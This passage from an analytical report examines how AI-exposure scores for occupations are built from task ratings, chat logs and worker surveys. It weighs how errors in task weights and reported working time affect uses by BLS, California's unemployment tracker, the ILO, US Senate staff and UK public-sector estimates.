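Yin and Ogut built separate versions of Anthropic's measure from consumer and business conversations. Higher exposure was associated with lower employment in the consumer version and higher employment in the business version, but none of the three positive estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero.

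They then tried to correct for who uses each platform by dividing each occupation's score by its over-representation:

corrected score = original score ÷ (share of conversations ÷ share of employment)

Computer and mathematical occupations are over-represented by a factor of about 9.5 in the consumer data, so correcting for this would shrink a typical score there to about a tenth of its original value. The correction reduced the estimated employment effect by 93% for Anthropic's measure, from 0.139 points to 0.010, and by 42% for Copilot. It also reduced by 45% the relationship that Massenkoff and McCrory had found between exposure and official projections of job growth.

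These reductions show that the estimates depend on who uses the platform, but they may exaggerate the error. Yin and Ogut describe Anthropic's measure as weighting the 2023 labels by each occupation's share of conversations, but in Mouchel and colleagues' formula, conversations matter mainly through the threshold of 100 uses. If that formula is right, an occupation with ten times as many conversations does not get ten times the score, and dividing by ten corrects too much. After the correction, the most exposed occupations include customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all of which are very large. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that for scores consisting only of conversation shares, the correction leaves only the occupation's share of employment. The 93% may therefore partly reflect a change from measuring exposure to measuring occupation size.

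### Asking workers which tasks they use AI for

A survey can sample workers whether or not they use AI, so its results need not depend on who uses each platform. Bick and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds. They showed each worker the ten most important activities that O\*NET lists for the worker's occupation, and asked which ones the worker did and which of those generative AI regularly helped with. They compared the distribution of AI use across 332 activities in the survey with that in chat records from three companies.

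| Sources compared | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and Anthropic (Claude) | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Microsoft (Copilot) | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 |

The ordinary correlations are all below 0.4, even between the chat records, largely because a few activities dominate each set. The ten most common activities account for 46 to 61% of chats, depending on the company, but only 22% of AI use in the survey. The rank correlations are higher, so the companies' chat records broadly agree on which activities are common, though they agree less with the survey.

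Part of the difference comes from classifying chats without knowing the user's job. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages are classified as editing written material, but only 2.4% of workers have occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity.

The two sources also measure different things. Bick and colleagues express the number of chats about a task as a product:

chats = task's share of work × share of workers who use AI for it × chats per use

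Suppose that fixing code and writing letters are equally common, and a fifth of workers use AI for each. If fixing code takes ten messages and a letter takes one, the usage logs will contain ten times as many messages about code. OpenAI's data count single messages, while Anthropic's and Microsoft's count whole conversations, so this distortion is probably worst for ChatGPT.

The survey is better at showing how many workers use AI for a task, but it relies entirely on self-report. Some people won't recognise automatic writing suggestions as generative AI, and others may hide or exaggerate their use. Workers ticked activities without saying how long they spent on them, so ten minutes of drafting counts as much as a full day. The ten activities also come from O\*NET's importance ratings, which are mostly based on earlier workers' answers. The results are fairly stable from round to round, with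 correlations of 0.73 to 0.76 for activities and about 0.8 for occupations, so the answers are reliable, though not necessarily valid.

### Comparing the errors on one scale

Several of these choices can be compared by the share of workers in jobs scoring above 0.5. The British figures come from Henseke and colleagues and the American ones from Mouchel and colleagues.

| Choice | Lowest share above 0.5 | Highest share above 0.5 |
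|---|---|---|
| Which of nine models rates the tasks (Britain) | Under 0.1% | 38% |
| Whether AI must save 50% or 25% of the time (Britain) | 4% | 29% |
| Credit for further software, 2023 labels (US) | 4% | 57% |
| Credit for further software, newer labels (US) | 11% | 37% |
| Whether models get evidence and workplace details to consider (US) | 30% | 53% |

No comparable figure exists for errors in reported time, but the formulas in the previous section give an idea of their size. Suppose an average job scores 0.14 with the strictest of the three newer models and 0.51 with the most lenient. To change the score as much, workers would have to report at least 37% of their week under the wrong tasks. If every label is 0 or 1, they would have to overstate their time on exposed tasks by a factor of 6.4 relative to their time on other tasks. The largest error in the experiment with shelving and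 typing was a factor of 1.8. So for national totals, the choice of rater and the credit for further software probably matter much more than errors in workers' reports.

That conclusion doesn't hold for every occupation. Replacing the usual core-and-supplemental weights with estimated time shares raised actuaries' estimated exposure from 37% to 89%, more than the gap between the averages of the strictest and most lenient models. Because those time shares are uncertain, the 52-point increase shows how much the choice of weights can matter but doesn't measure the error in workers' reports.

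The British study also compares time with other choices by how well each version of the score predicts reported AI use. Henseke and colleagues estimate that the survey's 44 activities cover only about a third of working hours. They measured how often a randomly chosen AI user scores higher than a randomly chosen non-user:

- The standard score, which treats the missing hours as similar to the recorded ones, gets 72% right.
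- Treating all the missing hours as unexposed reduces this to 66%, and treating them all as fully exposed reduces it to 52%, hardly better than guessing.
- Using the 2023 rubric instead reduces it by about four points.
- Changing the credit for further software changes it by less than one point.

The two assumptions about missing hours are deliberately extreme, so they give an upper limit on how much those hours could matter. Still, unrecorded time can affect which workers count as exposed more than the rubric does, although the rubric has more effect on how many do.

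The effects on employment estimates are harder to compare. The 2.4-fold range between raters and the 1.9-fold range between platforms come from different sets of scores. Yin and Ogut also state effects per standard deviation, so stretching every difference between occupations' scores by 30% would not change their estimates. The same stretch changed the result in the earlier calculations, which used effects per point of exposure. Those calculations also used assumed errors in reported time, because nobody has measured such errors across enough occupations to rerun an employment study without them.

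### Where the scores agree and what they predict

Exposure scores look much more reliable as broad rankings than as counts. Occupations rank similarly under the 2023 labels and the newer ones fitted to Claude use, with a correlation of 0.92, if tasks that need further software get at least half credit, but the correlation falls to 0.54 if those tasks get none. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) used 14 models to rate Chinese job advertisements, and its scores correlate at 0.79 with a 2021 American index based on the abilities each job requires. Because these studies use such different sources, their agreement is unlikely to be due to the peculiarities of one model or survey.

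Much of this agreement, however, reflects the divide between desk work and physical work. Gan compared ratings of what AI can do with observed Claude use and found a correlation of 0.60 across all occupations but 0.48 among white-collar ones. The scores are therefore better at distinguishing desk jobs from physical jobs than at distinguishing desk jobs from one another.

Exposure scores also predict where people use AI. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the 2023 scores with full credit for further software explain 50% of the variation in use between occupations and 44% of the variation between tasks. The 2021 index explains 53% of the variation between occupations. Each explains less than 9% of the variation between individual workers. No occupational score could explain more than 18% of it, because that is how much a worker's exact occupation explains.

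Many of the largest gaps between predicted and reported use are in clerical jobs. Bick and colleagues predict from the 2023 scores that 54% of receptionists and information clerks use generative AI, but only 8% say they do. For customer service representatives, the prediction is 61% and the reported share is 30%. Privacy rules and fixed procedures may prevent these workers from using tools that could help them. If so, the scores could be right about exposure but still predict adoption poorly.

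Evidence that the scores predict pay and employment is weaker. Henseke and colleagues found that the British pay gap between more and less exposed occupations narrowed after 2022 with ratings from any of the nine models, but it had started narrowing before ChatGPT was released. New job advertisements also fell in more exposed occupations under all nine models. When they accounted for how easily each job can be done from home, the relationship between exposure and new advertisements became significantly positive under seven models and was slightly negative under the other two.

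Gan found that American white-collar occupations with higher 2023 scores had slower employment growth in every period studied since 2012, including periods well before the technology existed. The relationship was stronger in 2022–2025 than in 2019–2022, which is consistent with an effect of AI, but the earlier period included the pandemic. The direction of the relationship with projected job growth depends on the measure. Yin and Ogut find that occupations with higher scores on Anthropic's measure have slower projected growth over the next decade, while those where more workers report using AI have faster projected growth.

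## How governments use exposure scores, and which uses the errors undermine

Governments use exposure scores to sort occupations into broad groups, decide where to offer help, count exposed workers, and estimate how many hours or jobs AI could replace. An agency that only wants to separate desk jobs from manual ones can tolerate errors that would ruin an estimate of job losses.

### Sorting occupations into broad groups

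In August 2026, BLS published its AI exposure categories alongside its employment projections for 2025–35. They place each of 831 occupations in one of four groups: low, moderate, high or very high. BLS calculates them as follows:

1. It takes scores from five outside sources. Three estimate what AI could do: the 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues, scores by Eisfeldt and colleagues based on the same labelling rule, and older scores by Felten, Raj and Seamans based on the abilities a job requires. The other two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.
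2. It converts each score into a percentile rank. A rank of 0.6 means that 60% of the scores in that source are lower.
3. It estimates missing ranks from the other sources and the occupation's broad group. This affects 211 of the 4,155 ranks, spread over 75 occupations.
4. It takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks.
5. A clustering algorithm then sorts the occupations into four groups according to these two medians.

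BLS bases its categories on ranks, which protects them from errors that all occupations share, such as lenient ratings of every job. The 2023 scores come in six versions, because the ratings are by either humans or GPT-4 and software that hasn't been built gets no credit, half credit or full credit. BLS uses the median of an occupation's six ranks, which reduces the effect of the dispute over how much credit such software should get.

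BLS adds no working-time weights. Of the five sources, only Anthropic's measure is known to include estimates of how long tasks take, and those estimates come from Claude. Errors in them can affect the categories because BLS takes the median of Anthropic's and Microsoft's ranks, and the median of two numbers is their average. Suppose an occupation ranks 0.4 in Anthropic's measure and 0.7 in Microsoft's, for a median of 0.55. If better time estimates raised the first rank to 0.6, the median would rise to 0.65. An extreme error in one of the three theoretical ranks may have no effect. If those ranks are 0.55, 0.6 and 0.9, correcting the 0.9 to 0.65 would leave the median at 0.6.

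The five sources are not fully independent, because three of them rely on the same rule. That rule produced the 2023 labels, which Anthropic's measure uses as a filter, and Eisfeldt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 apply it to O\*NET's tasks. If the rule misjudges an occupation, all three ranks could be wrong in the same direction.

BLS lists many caveats, but none of them covers task weights or working time. BLS warns that the theoretical sources assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 at the latest, that the usage data may overrepresent early adopters, and that a "low" category does not mean an occupation is safe. The categories also don't distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that does their work.

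The categories also show only which occupations are more exposed than others, not whether exposure is rising. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, every percentile rank would stay the same, and so would the categories.

### Deciding where to look and whom to help

Projections staff at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) used exposure scores to choose which occupations to research, according to their poster *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*. BLS does not calculate its employment projections from the scores, and the staff changed a projection only where they found convincing evidence. A score that is too high wastes some research time, while one that is too low could lead the staff to overlook an occupation.

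An occupation's exposure category is a weak indicator of its projected growth. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that 206 occupations are in the "very high" category, including customer service representatives and web developers. BLS expects employment to fall by 5% for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4% for web developers.

This caution can lead BLS to underestimate job losses when technology changes quickly. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) gives the example of photographic process workers. BLS expected their employment to fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014 because of digital cameras, but it fell by about 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. BLS acknowledges that its methods are not designed for very rapid change.

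California wants to use exposure measures as an early warning. Its unemployment tracker, launched in July 2026, follows benefit claims by how exposed each claimant's last occupation was to AI. The tracker is meant to help the state identify where people most need retraining and help finding work, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Introducing The Nation’s First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026). After BLS published its exposure categories, Nancy Farias, director of the California Employment Development Department, said in *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* that her department was working to combine measures like these with the state's employment data. The statement also mentions nearly $750,000 for an AI workforce strategy covering 45 local boards, but it contains no formula for distributing retraining money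 by category.

The tracker uses two exposure measures instead of the BLS categories. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. One is based on the 2023 scores and the other on Claude conversations. For the first, they report weighting tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings, although the main scores in *GPTs are GPTs* count core tasks double. Neither weighting measures how much time workers spend on each task.

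Job titles may cause larger errors than the task weights. Claimants choose their old occupation from a menu, and the state's codes are broad. One code covers both bookkeeping clerks, who score 0.80, and stock clerks, who score 0.18. Hyman and colleagues give everyone under this code the employment-weighted average of 0.53, which is above their 0.49 cutoff for high exposure. A laid-off stock clerk with that code therefore counts as highly exposed, and even a perfect record of the clerk's working day would not correct the error.

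This misclassification makes AI-related job losses harder to detect. Suppose a fifth of the claims in the high-exposure group come from people whose jobs AI barely affects. If AI raised claims by 10% among the rest, the group's total would rise by only 8%. Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. They did find increases among college graduates in those occupations and in the San Francisco Bay Area, but caution that the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

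They also checked the tracker against large layoffs that were plausibly linked to AI. Claims from exposed workers rose clearly afterward, so the tracker can detect at least concentrated losses. The overall trends were similar when they defined high exposure as the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 25%, and a newer usage measure did not change the main finding. They did not report a version with time weights.

### Counting exposed workers

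Counting exposed workers requires accurate scores, as well as an accurate ranking, at least near the cutoff. The ILO's global estimate, *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), drew on a sample of tasks from Poland's occupational classification and a survey of 1,640 workers about how far tasks could be automated. About a quarter of the world's employment falls into one of four exposure groups, according to a summary by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. The share is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones.

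The ILO's score counts every task equally, regardless of how much time workers spend on it. eTrade for all explains that an occupation's group depends on the average of its task scores and how much they vary, and that the highest group includes only occupations whose tasks nearly all score high. Workers' opinions do affect the score, through the labels.

Weighting tasks equally can put an occupation in the wrong group. The clinic receptionist's three tasks have labels of 0, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.41. Weighting them by the time the receptionist actually spends on each lowers the average to 0.35 and leaves the standard deviation almost unchanged, at 0.39. Receptionists are a large occupation, so moving them to another group could change a national count by many thousands of workers.

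Some of these errors may cancel out in a global total, because some occupations' scores are too high and others' too low. The contrast between rich and poor countries is probably more reliable than either percentage, since it reflects how many people work in offices and how many in fields. But it depends on the assumption that people with the same occupation do the same tasks everywhere. A secretary in a low-income country may spend much more time on paper files than one in Poland.

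### Converting exposure into jobs

In October 2025, Democratic staff on the US Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, working for Senator Bernie Sanders, published an estimate that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025) describes the method:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated 15,638 O\*NET tasks in 774 occupations. It judged whether AI, robots and other machines could automate each task fully, partially, only with a person involved, or not at all within ten years.
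2. The staff averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting core tasks double.
3. They converted each average into a percentage of employees displaced.
4. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

Nobody measured working time for this estimate. The staff in effect used the share of tasks that machines could do, with the usual 2:1 weights, in place of the share of work. Even correct time shares would not justify the third step, for which the staff give no formula. If machines could take over 40% of nurses' work, a hospital with ten nurses could manage with six only if the remaining work could be divided among those six and patients needed no more care than before.

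The conversion accounts for much of the gap between the Senate staff's estimate and the official projections. The staff's figures imply that machines would replace 83% of customer service representatives, or about 2.46 million jobs. BLS projects a net loss of 141,800 by 2035, about a seventeenth as many. The staff's figures also imply that machines would replace 54% of software developers, while BLS projected that employment in the occupation would grow 17.9% between 2023 and 2033. The figures aren't directly comparable, because BLS includes new demand and the Senate staff do not. BLS may also be too cautious, as it was about photographic workers. Even so, a gap this large can't come mainly from the time weights.

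The detailed results are far too precise. The staff estimate that machines would replace 3,310,372 fast food and counter workers, or 89% of them, but changing that share by one percentage point would change the count by about 37,000. The staff say that nobody knows what will happen and that their analysis has all of ChatGPT's limitations, but the title of their report refers to nearly 100 million jobs.

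### Converting exposure into hours

Workers' reports of their time matter most in two British estimates for the public sector. The first is the Alan Turing Institute's estimate that generative AI could support 41% of working time. *Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 49% in education and 33% in healthcare. The institute scored each activity in the ONS diaries with an adapted version of the 2023 rule, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025).

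Weighting by recorded minutes is an advantage over the American scores, but the diaries have limits. ONS collected 3,005 diaries from 1,915 people during 11 days in February 2024. Participants chose which two of eight working days to record, so they could avoid their busiest ones, and a February survey would miss most summer exam marking. ONS also warns that the daily averages can't be added up to weekly or annual totals, because it did not adjust the sample for people's working patterns, so the 41% can describe the days recorded but is a poor basis for calculating hours per year.

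Halving the time spent on all these activities would free only about 20% of working time, so the 41% figure is also not an estimate of time saved. The UK government's June 2025 press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, presents the figure as a share of tasks rather than working time.

The second estimate, from the same press release, is that Microsoft's Copilot could give 1,130 civil servants "a full year back" every year. This figure doesn't depend on exposure scores or task weights. It matches the result of multiplying 20,000 participants by the 13 days a year that survey respondents estimated they saved, then dividing by a working year of about 230 days. The UK government thus applies the respondents' average to all participants. If a fifth of them saved nothing and the rest saved 13 days, the total would be closer to 900 years.

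About 18 civil servants would have to pool the 26 minutes a day they each save to free one full-time colleague, which is hard when those minutes are scattered between meetings. So even an accurate total would not mean that 900 people could do other work.

### Which errors matter for which use

Better reports of working time would improve some of these estimates much more than others.

| Estimate | Task weights | Where working time enters |
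|---|---|---|
| BLS categories | Those of the five sources | Claude's time estimates, in Anthropic's measure |
| California's tracker, measure based on the 2023 scores | Importance ratings | Nowhere |
| ILO's count of exposed workers | All tasks equal | Nowhere |
| Senate staff's count of jobs | Core tasks count double | Nowhere, though the share of tasks stands in for the share of work |
| Turing Institute's 41% | Minutes recorded in diaries | Directly, as the weights |
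| Civil service Copilot trial | None | Workers' estimates of minutes saved |

The ILO's and the Senate staff's formulas don't account for how workers spend their time, so errors in workers' time reports don't affect their results. But leaving time out can cause larger errors than faulty memory would.

The uses also differ in which errors they can tolerate:

| Use | What must be accurate | Most harmful errors |
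|---|---|---|
| Sorting occupations into broad groups | The rough order of occupations | Errors that affect one type of job, such as manual workers forgetting their paperwork |
| Ranking occupations for retraining money | The order of similar occupations | Wrong time weights, missing tasks and inconsistent labels |
| Counting workers above a cutoff | The level of scores near the cutoff | Lenient or strict raters, credit for unbuilt software and shared overstatement of exposed tasks |
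| Converting exposure into hours, output or jobs | Levels, total hours, time saved and what happens to it | All of the above, plus exaggerated savings and the assumptions used in the conversion |

Of these uses, ranking occupations for retraining money is the one that time weights are most likely to change. A fund for the 25 most exposed occupations would replace eleven of them if it switched to estimated time shares. Broad categories are less sensitive because a change in rank often leaves an occupation in the same category. The "very high" category holds about a quarter of all occupations, so one that fell from 20th to 40th place would probably stay in it. Some occupations could still change category, such as actuaries, whose estimated exposure more than doubled with time shares.

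Even an accurate ranking by exposure may be the wrong list for a retraining fund to use. Web developers are highly exposed, but their occupation is growing, so retraining them would do little good. California's approach of adding benefit claims is better in this respect because it starts with people who have lost their jobs.

### Whether coarse categories are good enough to act on

Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, calls exposure scores conjecture rather than measurement and warns that they can't separate AI's effect from everything else in the economy. Michelle Yin, writing for IZA World of Labor, argues that governments should not base reskilling priorities on a single estimate from one AI model, because the measurements are so unstable that treating them as precise is "guesswork".

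The agencies reply, in effect, that workers are making decisions now and that a rough guide is better than none. BLS says that the potential effects of AI are an important part of career planning and offers the categories to help people make informed choices. Hyman and colleagues call exposure measures the best available indication of where AI may affect jobs.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yin doesn't want to abandon the scores, and Equitable Growth accepts that they can inform the targeting of government support. BLS meets part of Yin's objection by combining several sources and publishing groups instead of exact scores. The remaining dispute is over how much a government should rely on a category, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do. California's strategy money comes to less than $17,000 per local board. A board that studies the wrong occupation can study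 another one next year, but a worker who is refused a retraining grant because of a category may not get a second chance.

Surveys show that exposure scores explain about half the variation in AI use between occupations, so Equitable Growth goes too far in saying that nobody can yet compare the scores with evidence. This finding supports using the scores to identify where AI is likely to spread, as BLS and California do. The evidence for converting them into job losses is much weaker.

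The main danger in career advice is that readers will mistake exposure for a forecast, even though BLS explains on another page that it is not one. A student who sees "very high" next to web developers might avoid a growing occupation. Printing the projected change in employment beside the exposure category would help more than another caveat.

### Reporting scores more safely

Agencies could calculate each score with several sets of weights and mark the occupations whose treatment changes. The clinic receptionist scores 0.50 with equal weights and 0.35 with time shares. Both scores are above a cutoff of 0.3, so the choice of weights doesn't matter there. If the cutoff is 0.4, only the first score is above it, and the agency should look more closely before it refuses anyone. California already makes this kind of comparison with different cutoffs and usage measures, and could add weights with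 little extra work.

Yin recommends publishing a range of plausible estimates instead of a single number. A range would be especially useful for counts of workers and jobs, because how much credit a score gives to unbuilt software can by itself make the total many times larger or smaller. But a range across existing scores is not a margin of error, because the scores all share some errors, such as tasks missing from O\*NET's lists, and the true figure could fall outside the range.

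Scores also need regular updates, since the theoretical sources behind the BLS categories describe the AI of 2023 or earlier. BLS publishes new projections every year and could recalculate the categories at the same time. But if a newer model rates the tasks, some of the change in scores could come from the switch in models rather than from progress in AI. To separate the two, an agency could ask the new model to rate the tasks twice, once assuming the AI of 2023 and once assuming today's. The difference between the two sets of ratings would be a better estimate of AI's progress than a comparison with the old model's ratings. The agency would also have to publish the scores themselves, because percentile ranks would not change if progress raised every job's score equally.

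Agencies could first find the occupations that cross a funding cutoff when the weights change, and collect diaries or observations only for those. This would avoid the expense of timing every task in more than 800 occupations.
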